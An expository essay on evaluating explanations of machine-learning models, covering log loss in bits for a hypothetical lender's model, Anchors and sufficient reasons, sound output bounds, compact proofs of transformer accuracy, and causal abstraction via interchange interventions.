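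### The lender's model in bits

Logarithms to base 2 give these quantities in bits. If an explanation gave probability *p* to the decision that the model made about an applicant, its cost for that applicant is:

> cost in bits = log₂(1/*p*)

The penalty is 0 bits if the explanation gave the model's actual decision a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave a half, and 2 bits if it gave a quarter. If it gave a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite. The average penalty is also the smallest average number of bits per applicant that someone who already had the explanation would need to record the model's decisions.

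The income rule matches the model for all 850 applicants outside the middle income band and for 100 of the 150 inside it. The table gives the average cost for several ways of stating what the analyst knows.

| Explanation | Bits per applicant outside the band | Bits per applicant inside the band | Bits per applicant overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, stated as certain | 0 | infinite | infinite |
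| The rule, with a 5% chance of error for everyone | 0.074 | 1.490 | 0.286 |
| The rule as certain outside the band, even odds inside | 0 | 1 | 0.150 |
| The rule as certain outside the band, a one-third chance of error inside | 0 | 0.918 | 0.138 |
| Even odds for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the rule is stated as certain, it is false, and a single mismatch would have been enough to make the penalty infinite. Because the penalty is the same for a rule that fails once and one that fails 500 times, the percentage of matches is still worth reporting.

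Admitting a 5% chance of error makes the explanation true again, with a log loss of 0.286 bits. Saying where the errors are cuts the loss by more than half, to 0.138 bits. Of this reduction, 0.063 bits come from removing needless doubt about the 850 applicants outside the band, and 0.086 come from removing misplaced confidence inside it, where 5% is far too low an error rate.

Inside the band, the rule adds little information. With even odds, uncertainty about the model's decision is 1 bit per person, and using the rule with its correct error rate lowers that to 0.918 bits. If an applicant on 32,000 hears that the model approves incomes above 30,000, this removes only about 8% of her uncertainty, although it sounds like a complete answer.

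The coarse explanation, that the model approves incomes above 35,000 and declines incomes below 25,000, makes no claim about incomes in between. Treating it as giving even odds there is a convention. The baseline of 1 bit is also a convention, since it assumes no knowledge of how often the model approves people. If the model approved 80% of applicants, someone who knew only that would have an average log loss of 0.722 bits. In Balagopalan and colleagues' example of a model that predicted a pass for over 99% of law students, "nearly everyone passes" would have a log loss of at most 0.08 bits, but there was very little to explain. An explanation's log loss can be interpreted only by comparing it with the loss from knowing just the base rate.

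The evidence for certainty outside the band is also weaker than it looks. If the true rate of mismatches there were 0.35%, 850 applicants would still show none about one time in twenty. Stating a 0.35% chance of error instead of none adds about 0.004 bits to the overall loss if no mismatch ever appears, and avoids an infinite loss if one does. For new applicants, stating that small chance is clearly the better choice unless someone can prove that the rule holds for every possible applicant outside the band.

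The same method works for ranges of numbers. If a reader treats every value in a range as equally likely, each halving of the range adds one bit of precision. "The risk is between 10% and 60%" is one bit more precise than "between 0% and 100%", and "between 20% and 30%" adds another 2.3 bits, provided the model's figure lies in the range.

### Which observations to average over

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for precision takes an average over observations drawn from the set of all possible observations, but it doesn't specify their probabilities. They write that the average assumes the explanation is true, which suggests using the explanation's own probabilities. The choice makes a large difference for the lender's model. The table gives the average of log₂ *p* per applicant and includes an overconfident version of the income rule, with a stated error rate of 1%.

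| What the average is over | Rule with 1% error | Rule with 5% error | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual decisions | −0.346 | −0.286 | −1 |
| Every possible decision, equally weighted | −3.33 | −2.20 | −1 |
| The decisions that the explanation itself predicts | −0.081 | −0.286 | −1 |

Averaging over the model's actual decisions gives the negative of the cost, which would make "precision" another measure of fidelity. Weighting every possible decision equally makes the vaguest explanation the most precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can't intend that, because they mark down any method that fails to penalise vague predictions in their scoring guide. Only averaging over the explanation's own probabilities gives the 1% version the highest precision, as their description requires.

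Wojtowicz and DeDeo write the average this way and note that it equals the negative entropy of the explanation:

> precision = sum over possible observations *x* of P(*x* | explanation) × log P(*x* | explanation)

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Precision therefore reaches its maximum of zero when an explanation gives one outcome a probability of 1, and it falls as the probabilities spread out. The analyst can calculate precision without running the model, so a false explanation can be as precise as a true one.

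Comparing an explanation's precision with its actual loss exposes overconfidence. The 1% version implies a loss of 0.081 bits, but its actual loss is 0.346 bits. The version that gives a one-third chance of error inside the band and none outside has an implied loss and an actual loss of 0.138 bits. Even odds also pass this check, since both losses are 1 bit, so the analyst wants an explanation whose implied and actual losses match and are low.

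Wojtowicz and DeDeo don't treat precision as always good. Definite predictions are easier to refute and to learn from, but in an uncertain situation a less definite explanation leaves room for more possibilities. Some statisticians go further and recommend the *least* precise probabilities that fit what is known, which is called the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, an analyst who knows only that the income rule fails for 5% of applicants should give every applicant a 5% chance of error. If the analyst also knows that every failure is in the middle band, the probabilities must reflect that, which makes the explanation more precise.

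An explanation can be highly precise without being useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a record of every calculation that a network performs on an input. They rate it highly for both accuracy and precision, but still think it is a poor explanation, mainly because it is as complicated as the network.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

An explanation can be simpler than its model because it leaves something out or because it misdescribes something. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, draws this distinction for scientific descriptions in general. *Abstraction* leaves things out while still giving a literally true description. *Idealisation* treats things as having features they clearly don't have, for the sake of simplicity. He credits Martin Thomson-Jones with essentially the same view from 2005. Every description leaves something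 out, but a scientist could in principle avoid idealisation.

One description can both abstract and idealise, though not with the same feature. Simple models of evolution often track the frequencies of alternative versions of one gene and ignore the rest of the organism, which is abstraction. They may also assume an infinite population with no mutation, which is idealisation, and any idealisation means the description as a whole is not literally true. For the lender, the coarse explanation is an abstraction because it leaves out the middle band. If the analyst knows about the mismatches and offers the plain income rule anyway, the rule is an idealisation because it describes the model as having a sharp cut-off at 30,000.

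Godfrey-Smith points out that it can be hard simply to omit something in mathematics. Leaving friction out of an equation gives the same equation as setting friction to zero, even if the scientist claims only to have ignored it. Similarly, a linear surrogate with no term for the combination of two inputs describes a model in which those inputs don't interact. If they do interact, the surrogate is wrong about some outputs. The analyst can turn this error back into an omission by adding a wide enough margin, such as "within five percentage points".

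In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) compare missing detail with false detail in a small experiment. Their model was a decision tree that used ten measurements of handwriting to identify which of 12 copyists had written part of a twelfth-century Bible. The tree was short enough that they could read its rules and check explanations against them. They used LIME to explain one decision three times: with the original measurements, with coarse ranges in place of exact values, and with three randomly chosen measurements changed to an unrealistic value. They tracked the loss of detail with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

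| Inputs given to LIME | Information about the original measurements | Information about the tree's output | LIME's R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Three values changed | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Coarse ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The coarse ranges lost about 90% of the information about the measurements but only about a sixth of the information about the tree's output. The explanation built on these ranges agreed with the tree's real rules better than the one built on changed values. One of the changed measurements was important to the decision, and LIME then seems to have given the wrong sign to some inputs' effects. Yet LIME's R-squared against the tree was highest for that misleading explanation.

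This is one decision by one tree, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen. The mutual information estimates are also rough. Changing the inputs can't add information about the tree's output, so the rise from 0.49 to 0.51 must be estimation error.

Leaving something out of an explanation can mislead people even when what remains is true. Godfrey-Smith describes how people leave something out, find the result useful and conclude that what they left out doesn't exist. A subtler mistake is to treat a summary as if it were a part of the system, as ProPublica did when it interpreted its own coefficient for race in the COMPAS dispute.

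### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", using "explanation" to mean a surrogate. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model.

This is right in one important respect for a surrogate that gives a definite output for every input. Such a surrogate is either wrong somewhere or matches the model everywhere, in which case the lender can use it instead. But a surrogate that matched every output could still use different inputs from the model, as in Rudin's criticism of ProPublica, so it wouldn't *equal* the model.

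The argument doesn't apply to an explanation that is true but partial. The coarse explanation is correct wherever it makes a claim, but the lender couldn't replace the model with it, because 150 people would get no decision. An explanation has to be wrong somewhere only if it makes a definite prediction for every case and is too simple to match all the model's outputs. The analyst can avoid error by making some predictions less definite.

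Rudin also argues that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. The argument is a good one when nobody knows which tenth is wrong, but if the analyst can say where the errors fall, readers can rely on the rest of the explanation. The errors also don't necessarily justify distrusting the model, because the lender can check its accuracy against the repayment record without any explanation. But that check doesn't show whether the reasons for the model's decisions are acceptable.

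Rudin would probably reply that a partial statement may omit what matters. Her paper separately argues that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, even when both it and the model are correct. Her example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. For one picture of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" was nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map may correctly show which parts of the picture the network used, but if the maps are the same for both labels, they give no reason to expect one label over the other. They are no more precise about the label than a guess from the base rates. Rudin adds that researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

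This is a strong objection to saliency maps and a weaker one to the coarse income statement, which reduces the average uncertainty from 1 bit per applicant to 0.15. But all of the remaining uncertainty is about the 150 people in the middle band, so the low average is little use to them.

Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, because such a model is its own explanation, with no errors or gaps. For predicting rearrest, she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Her case is hard to dispute where such a model exists. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but many developers believe that deep networks are significantly more accurate for tasks such as translation and image recognition. For those tasks, developers may have to choose between a surrogate that sometimes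 misrepresents the model and a true explanation that leaves things out.

### When a false explanation is still useful

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates while granting that they work differently from the model and sometimes predict the wrong output. He denies that they therefore give people little understanding. Similarly, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, but students who learn it still understand something about gases.

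He argues that LIME idealises a model in similar ways. It replaces a complicated calculation with a simple one that people can follow. It gives some inputs a weight of zero, which marks them as unimportant even if the model uses them slightly. It also ignores large changes to an input and concentrates on small ones, because a loan applicant gains more from learning the effect of a small rise in income than the effect of a huge change in her existing loans.

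The comparison with the gas law is weaker than it seems because, as Fleisher says, the law's limits are well understood. LIME's weights come with no such limits. A physicist also knows that "no interactions" is deliberately false, but a loan applicant who sees a zero can't tell whether the model ignores that input or responds to it weakly. Stating the range in which the simplification works and the size of the errors within it would fix both problems. The surrogate would then be a convenient way to express a true but less precise claim.

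Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not a fault, but she wants a test that separates useful distortions from deceptive ones. The London Underground map usefully distorts the real paths of the tunnels. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distortion made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

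Sullivan takes one standard from the philosophy of science that allows scientists to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, which physicists can confirm by adding more detailed corrections that hardly change the answer. An analyst could test a surrogate the same way, by adding detail and checking whether its predictions change. Sullivan applies the standard to the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods (a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the decision) and finds that they often fail it.

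Part of Fleisher's defence needs a looser standard. One of his examples, a model of why vampire bats share food, assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. He says it sets aside things that *do* make a difference, so that the effect of returning favours stands out. LIME does the same when it ignores an input that would matter if it changed a lot. This may be reasonable for a scientist who wants to see one pattern at a time, but it could mislead an applicant whose circumstances are about to change a lot.

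Fleisher accepts that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which inputs mattered most, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare now. He argues only that there is no reason in principle to give up on them. He is stricter about the reasons a lender owes an applicant. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, he writes, that had better be what drove the decision. If the invented lender's model uses occupation and never receives incomes, the income rule fails this requirement for every applicant, including the 950 whose decisions it predicts correctly.

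## Coarse explanations that are guaranteed to hold

A lender that makes a more limited claim about its model, such as a rule for some applicants or a range of outputs, still has to check that the claim is true. Running the model on random inputs can show that the claim is nearly always right. Proving mathematically that it is always right usually takes far more computing.

### Rules that apply to some inputs

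*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains one decision at a time with a rule that makes the model's output nearly certain. If a model classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule might be that the review contains both "not" and "bad". The rule doesn't apply to reviews that lack one or both words.

To test a rule, the method generates altered inputs that satisfy it. For a review, it keeps "not" and "bad" and swaps other words for random ones of the same grammatical type. For a table of people, it keeps the values that the rule mentions and takes the rest from a random row. Two quantities then describe the rule:

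> reliability = share of the altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original output
>
> coverage = share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule

Ribeiro and colleagues call the first quantity precision, but it measures output fidelity on the inputs that the rule covers, so "reliability" is a clearer name. They set a minimum reliability of 95% and search for the rule with the highest coverage that reaches it:

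1. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It extends each current rule by one condition, in every way that fits the input it is explaining.
3. It estimates the reliability of the extended rules by running the model on altered inputs, and spends most of its runs on the rules still competing for a place.
4. It keeps the ten most reliable rules and extends them again.
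5. When a rule passes the threshold, the search drops every rule with lower coverage, because further conditions can only reduce coverage.

The method also allows a 5% chance that sampling error has let through a rule whose real reliability is below 95%.

Some of the rules expose faults in the models. One model answered "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph of a dog, and the rule for that answer was only that the question contains "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Another model predicted whether people would be rearrested after prison, and one rule for a prediction of rearrest included being male and black. This is better evidence that the model used race than ProPublica had for COMPAS, because the altered rows combine one person's race with other people's values. If the model had ignored race, adding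 it to the rule would have lowered the coverage without making the rule more reliable.

On three data sets and three types of model, the rules' average reliability for real, unseen people ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling below 95% in two of the nine combinations. On average, they covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of people. Simulated users who applied LIME's explanations to everyone were right 66% to 81% of the time. For one of the rearrest models, a single rule covered 4.8% of people on average, but ten rules chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

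Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict an income model's outputs for new people, with "I don't know" as an option. After seeing one anchor, the students answered 43% of the questions and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they answered 89% but got only 68% of those right, so they gave wrong answers to about 28 of every 100 questions. After two explanations, the groups were about equally accurate, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME, and the LIME group still answered more questions. But on the rearrest data, the students were right 96% of the time after two anchors and 73% after two LIME explanations.

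Rules work worst for inputs near a decision boundary. The model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the rule for him needed nine of his 12 recorded attributes, so it would apply to very few other people. The invented lender's applicants in the middle income band would probably get similarly narrow rules.

Reliability is an average over everyone a rule covers, so a rule can be reliable overall and still fail often for one group. Suppose that 600 of the invented lender's applicants earn over 30,000, and the model approves 575 of them. The rule "income above 30,000" is then 96% reliable for approval. But if all 25 refusals are among the 75 people who earn between 30,000 and 35,000, the rule fails for a third of that group. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes stricter rules, which must reach the chosen reliability at every point in the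 region they cover. If the refusals were spread evenly between 30,000 and 35,000, the analyst would have to start the rule at 35,000, and its coverage would fall from 60% to 52.5% of applicants.

### Reasons with no exceptions

A *sufficient reason* is a set of an input's values that fixes the model's output whatever the other values are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else about it. They call each way of filling in the remaining values a *completion*. A set *S* of inputs is a sufficient reason for the model's output on *x* if every completion gets the same output:

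> for every possible input *z*: *f*(*x*'s values for the inputs in *S*, *z*'s values for the rest) = *f*(*x*)

Two sufficient reasons for different outputs can't apply to the same input, because the model would have to give that input both outputs. Anchors have exceptions, so two anchors with different outputs may apply to the same input, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

The absence of exceptions can make a reason very long. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income unless at least one of 20 fraud warnings is present, and each warning appears independently for 0.2% of people. A sufficient reason for an approval has to include the high income and the absence of all 20 warnings. Yet a high income alone leads to approval 96% of the time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe how such cases led researchers to a relaxed definition, in which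 the output need only stay the same with some minimum probability *δ*:

> P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* has *x*'s values for the inputs in *S*) ≥ *δ*

Setting *δ* to 1 gives the strict definition. With *δ* at 0.95, "high income" is enough to explain the approval above. Anchors uses much the same criterion but estimates the probability by sampling, and its conditions can cover a range of values.

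### What a guarantee costs to compute

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer different questions about a model with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. For the hard problems, no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
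|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is a sufficient reason | fast | fast | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | hard (NP-complete) | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Count the completions that get a given output | fast | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

The relaxed definition can be harder to check than the strict one. To check a strict reason for a linear classifier, an analyst sets every remaining input to its least favourable value and runs the model once. To find the exact probability for a relaxed reason, the analyst needs to know how many combinations of the remaining values keep the output the same, and 40 yes/no inputs have about a trillion combinations. For neural networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) places the search for the shortest relaxed reason in a complexity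 class that theorists believe is harder than the class for the shortest strict reason.

A shorter search looks only for a reason from which no input can be removed. The analyst starts with all the inputs and tries to drop each in turn. This works for strict reasons because adding an input to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient, but it can fail for relaxed ones. Suppose a model declines only people who have both missed a payment and recently moved house, and that each applies to 10% of people, independently of the other. Before we know anything about an applicant, the probability of approval is 99%. If we learn that she missed a payment, it falls to 90%. At a threshold of 95%, the empty set passes but the set containing only the missed payment fails. An analyst who stops when every single removal fails may therefore overlook a much smaller set that passes. For decision trees, Bassan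 and colleagues report that finding a strict reason with no superfluous inputs is fast, but Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a relaxed one is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues prove that this difficulty disappears if the probability is averaged over all the cases in a data set. Knowing more inputs never lowers that average, so an analyst can find a set with no unnecessary inputs in a manageable time, even for a neural network. Such a set shows which inputs usually determine the model's decisions, so it is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model declined her.

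All these results concern exact answers in the worst case. Anchors avoids the exact computation by sampling, and the explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate.

### Ranges of outputs

A range of outputs is a *sound bound* if it contains the model's output for every input it covers. This small function shows how an analyst can calculate one:

> *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2

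ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. When *x* is at most 1, the second term is 0, so the output equals *x*. When *x* is above 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic finds a range without this analysis, by calculating the lowest and highest possible values at each step. ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) is between 0 and 1. These bounds put the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same *x*. The output could reach 2 only if *x* were 2 in the first term and no more than 1 in the second.

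Splitting the inputs into smaller pieces limits how far the two values of *x* can differ. The table's last column compares each result with the true range, using the earlier convention that halving a range adds one bit of precision.

| Pieces of the input range | Range for each piece | Overall range | Bits of precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 | 1.58 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | | |
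| 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | | |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | | |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.58 |

Every overall range is true, and each is tighter than the one before. Cutting the upper half into *n* equal pieces gives a maximum of 1 + 1/*n*, so it takes 100 pieces to bring the maximum down to 1.01. This soon becomes impossible with many inputs, since halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Noticing that the two terms rise together above 1 gives the exact answer in one step.

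Interval arithmetic is a simple form of *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about computer programs. An analyst runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, and the description at each step must include every value the program could produce there. Descriptions that also record how values are related give tighter ranges but take more computation.

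Sampling has the opposite error. Running the function at 0.5 and 1.5 gives outputs of 0.5 and 1, but the true range is wider. An analyst who uses both methods knows that the true range contains the sampled range and lies within the calculated one.

### Explaining a smaller network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use output ranges to find sufficient reasons for image classifiers. They merge units that behave similarly to make a much smaller network, whose outputs are ranges that contain the original network's outputs. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, no completion can change the prediction. A sufficient reason for the small network is therefore also one for the original.

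Their example is a network with three inputs that scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. Any input outside the reason can take any value between 0 and 1.

| Inputs in the reason | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | class 2 guaranteed |
| 2 and 3 | three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | class 2 guaranteed |
| 3 | three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
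| 3 | two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | class 2 guaranteed |

With three units merged, the ranges for input 3 alone overlap, so we can't tell from the small network whether input 3 is enough. We can tell from a slightly larger network that it is. The illustration merges units in a simplified way that isn't always sound, but the real method adds error terms that make the merging sound.

The full procedure starts with every pixel in the reason and a network with a tenth of the original units. It tries to remove one pixel at a time. If the ranges overlap, it looks for an altered image that could change the small network's answer and runs that image on the original. If the original's answer changes too, the pixel stays in the reason. Otherwise the overlap may come only from the merging, so the procedure splits some merged units and tries again. It ends with the same reason the standard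 method would find on the full network, and stopping early still gives a true but longer reason.

Bassan and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, small photographs and road signs, where it took 41%, 36% and 56% less time, respectively, than the standard method. Explaining a road sign still took nearly three hours on average. Under a time limit, the reasons it gave for digits contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

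"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than for Barceló and colleagues. The guarantee covers only images in which each pixel outside the reason changes by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. If black is 0 and white is 1, these changes are too small to notice. To cover larger changes, a reason must include more pixels. When Bassan and colleagues raised the permitted change for digits from 0.007 to 0.012, the average reason grew from 59 pixels to 219.

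Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations for digits, 3% for photographs and 17% for road signs were sufficient by this standard. These results are consistent with Anchors' own guarantee, which covers randomly altered images and allows exceptions. A network's answer can stay the same in 95% of random tests and still change for a few carefully chosen images, and a proof has to rule out all such images.

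Bassan and colleagues also report that 93% of the pixels in their reasons for road-sign predictions were on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This compares the explanation with what people would look at, so it doesn't measure fidelity. The road-sign network had an accuracy of 84.8%, and the method can also prove sufficient reasons for the network's wrong answers.

### Proving a model's accuracy from its mechanism

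In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a model. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), each from different random settings, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

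Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, which combines information from the four positions and gives larger numbers more weight. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention weights, average accuracy was practically unchanged.

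Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a figure from a model's internal numbers with an argument that this figure can never exceed the model's accuracy. They measure a proof's length mainly by how much calculation its program needs. Of their 102 proof strategies, 100 are variants of the short proof in the last two rows of this table.

| Proof | Average proved minimum accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
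|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without tracking shared numbers | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proof in the second row relies on how attention mixes its inputs. A model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the final number and at most one other number from the original. The program therefore has far fewer cases to check and can reuse much of its work between them.

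The proof in the third row uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the whole group. The problem from the interval example also arises here, because bounding two terms separately allows a number they share to have two values at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the shared number's average effect from one term to the other before calculating the bounds. This change alone raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

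A model that is right 99.9% of the time is also "at least 70.2% accurate", although that figure greatly understates how good the model is. The proved figure holds even if the account of the mechanism is wrong, because the program sets whatever the account leaves unexplained to its worst possible values. A poor account therefore leads to a low figure, so the figure can serve as a test of process fidelity. Gross and colleagues found that proofs treating attention as depending on size alone gave tighter bounds for models in which this was closer to the truth. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how close it was to the truth explained about 41% of the variation between models.

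A high proved accuracy alone doesn't show that anyone understands the model, because running the model on every sequence proves its exact accuracy without any explanation. A low proved accuracy may mean that the model is inaccurate, the explanation is wrong, or the proof discards too much detail. Gross and colleagues account for the model's own inaccuracy by dividing the proved accuracy by the actual accuracy. But for a larger model with too many possible inputs to check, they would have only an estimate of the actual accuracy.

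Proofs could help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024, in which two teams published incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performs the same task. If a proof based on one mechanism gave a tighter bound than an equally long proof based on the other, that would be a reason to prefer the first mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs account for many of the qualities of a good explanation.

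### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

Short proofs are hard to get mainly because a proof must allow for the worst combination of everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 20 unexplained parts of a network each change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the changes are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically shift the total by less than 0.5. But unless the proof rules out the case where they all go in the same direction, it has to allow for a shift of 2, which could easily reverse the answer.

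Errors can also grow as they pass through a network. If each layer could double any error that reaches it, an error of 0.01 might exceed 10 after ten layers. The real network may never produce an error near that size, but we can't assume this in a proof without justifying it.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even with a single layer. The attention weights come from multiplying several tables of numbers, and replacing the product with a simple pattern based on size causes only a small error. But when they simplified each table separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Multiplying the full tables would have solved this, but they were trying to avoid that calculation.

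They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem could be much worse in larger networks. Their models had one attention layer and lacked other components that most transformers have. They also found no short way to handle the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the models.

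Researchers usually test an explanation of how a network works by intervening on a sample of inputs, which measures how large the errors typically are but can miss rare failures. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could similarly replace worst-case bounds with reasoned estimates of how errors usually combine. That might allow short arguments for larger models, but the resulting figure would no longer be guaranteed.

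## Coarse descriptions of a network's internal computation

Proofs soon become impractical as networks get larger, so researchers usually test their descriptions of how a large network works instead. They write down a short algorithm, say which part of the network carries out each step, and change values inside the network to see whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when an algorithm is a true simplification of a network. The algorithm leaves out nearly all of the network's numbers, but it is still a definite claim about the intermediate results the network computes.

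### Adding three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first stores *a* + *b* at some location and then adds *c*. An analyst tests this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the values at that location, which should represent 9.
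2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the values at that location with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12, instead of the usual 6.

This one result doesn't show that the location holds *a* + *b*. Each digit in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a location that held the sum of any two digits would also give 12. Using values from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish these possibilities.

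| What the location holds | Output on (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output on (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Analysts therefore run many tests and report the share that the network passes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition of this score:

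> interchange intervention accuracy = share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts

If the digits are random, a location with no effect on the output would score only 6.7%, which is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. A location that held *b* + *c* would score no higher, so a high score would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

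The inserted values always come from a real run of the network, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation holds for values that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as a weaker condition than full abstraction, which also covers those values.

Interchange interventions are stricter than the older method of *probing*, in which researchers train a small model to read some quantity from a network's internal values. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it answered 88.5% of test questions correctly. Probes could read the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers tried, but interventions at only a few of those locations affected BERT's answer as the hypothesis predicted.

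### Hypotheses that claim less

Suppose the analyst claims only that the network outputs *a* + *b* + *c*, not how it does so. With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs, so this hypothesis makes 1,000 predictions, and a network that had memorised every answer would satisfy them all. The hypothesis that the network stores *a* + *b* makes a prediction for every pair of inputs, or about a million predictions. Any network that satisfies this second hypothesis also satisfies the first, but many networks satisfy only the first. LIME's surrogates are like the first hypothesis because, in the terms of Geiger and colleagues' 2023 theory, they relate an input to an output with nothing in between.

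The theory allows three ways to make a description coarser. An analyst can ignore some of the network's variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of the same variable. Merging values can make an explanation better as well as shorter. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was crimson", which wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

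Merging can also make a description false. Another of the paper's examples describes ordinary addition with a coarse model that first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30, but the real total, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so its average error across all 100 is 4.5. Predicting "30 or 40" instead would make the description true again, but less precise.

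### When the network makes mistakes

Interchange intervention accuracy often falls when the network makes mistakes, because the hypothesis is usually an algorithm that always gives the correct answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that if both runs use the same input, the score is input–output accuracy, so every mistake by the network counts as a failed test.

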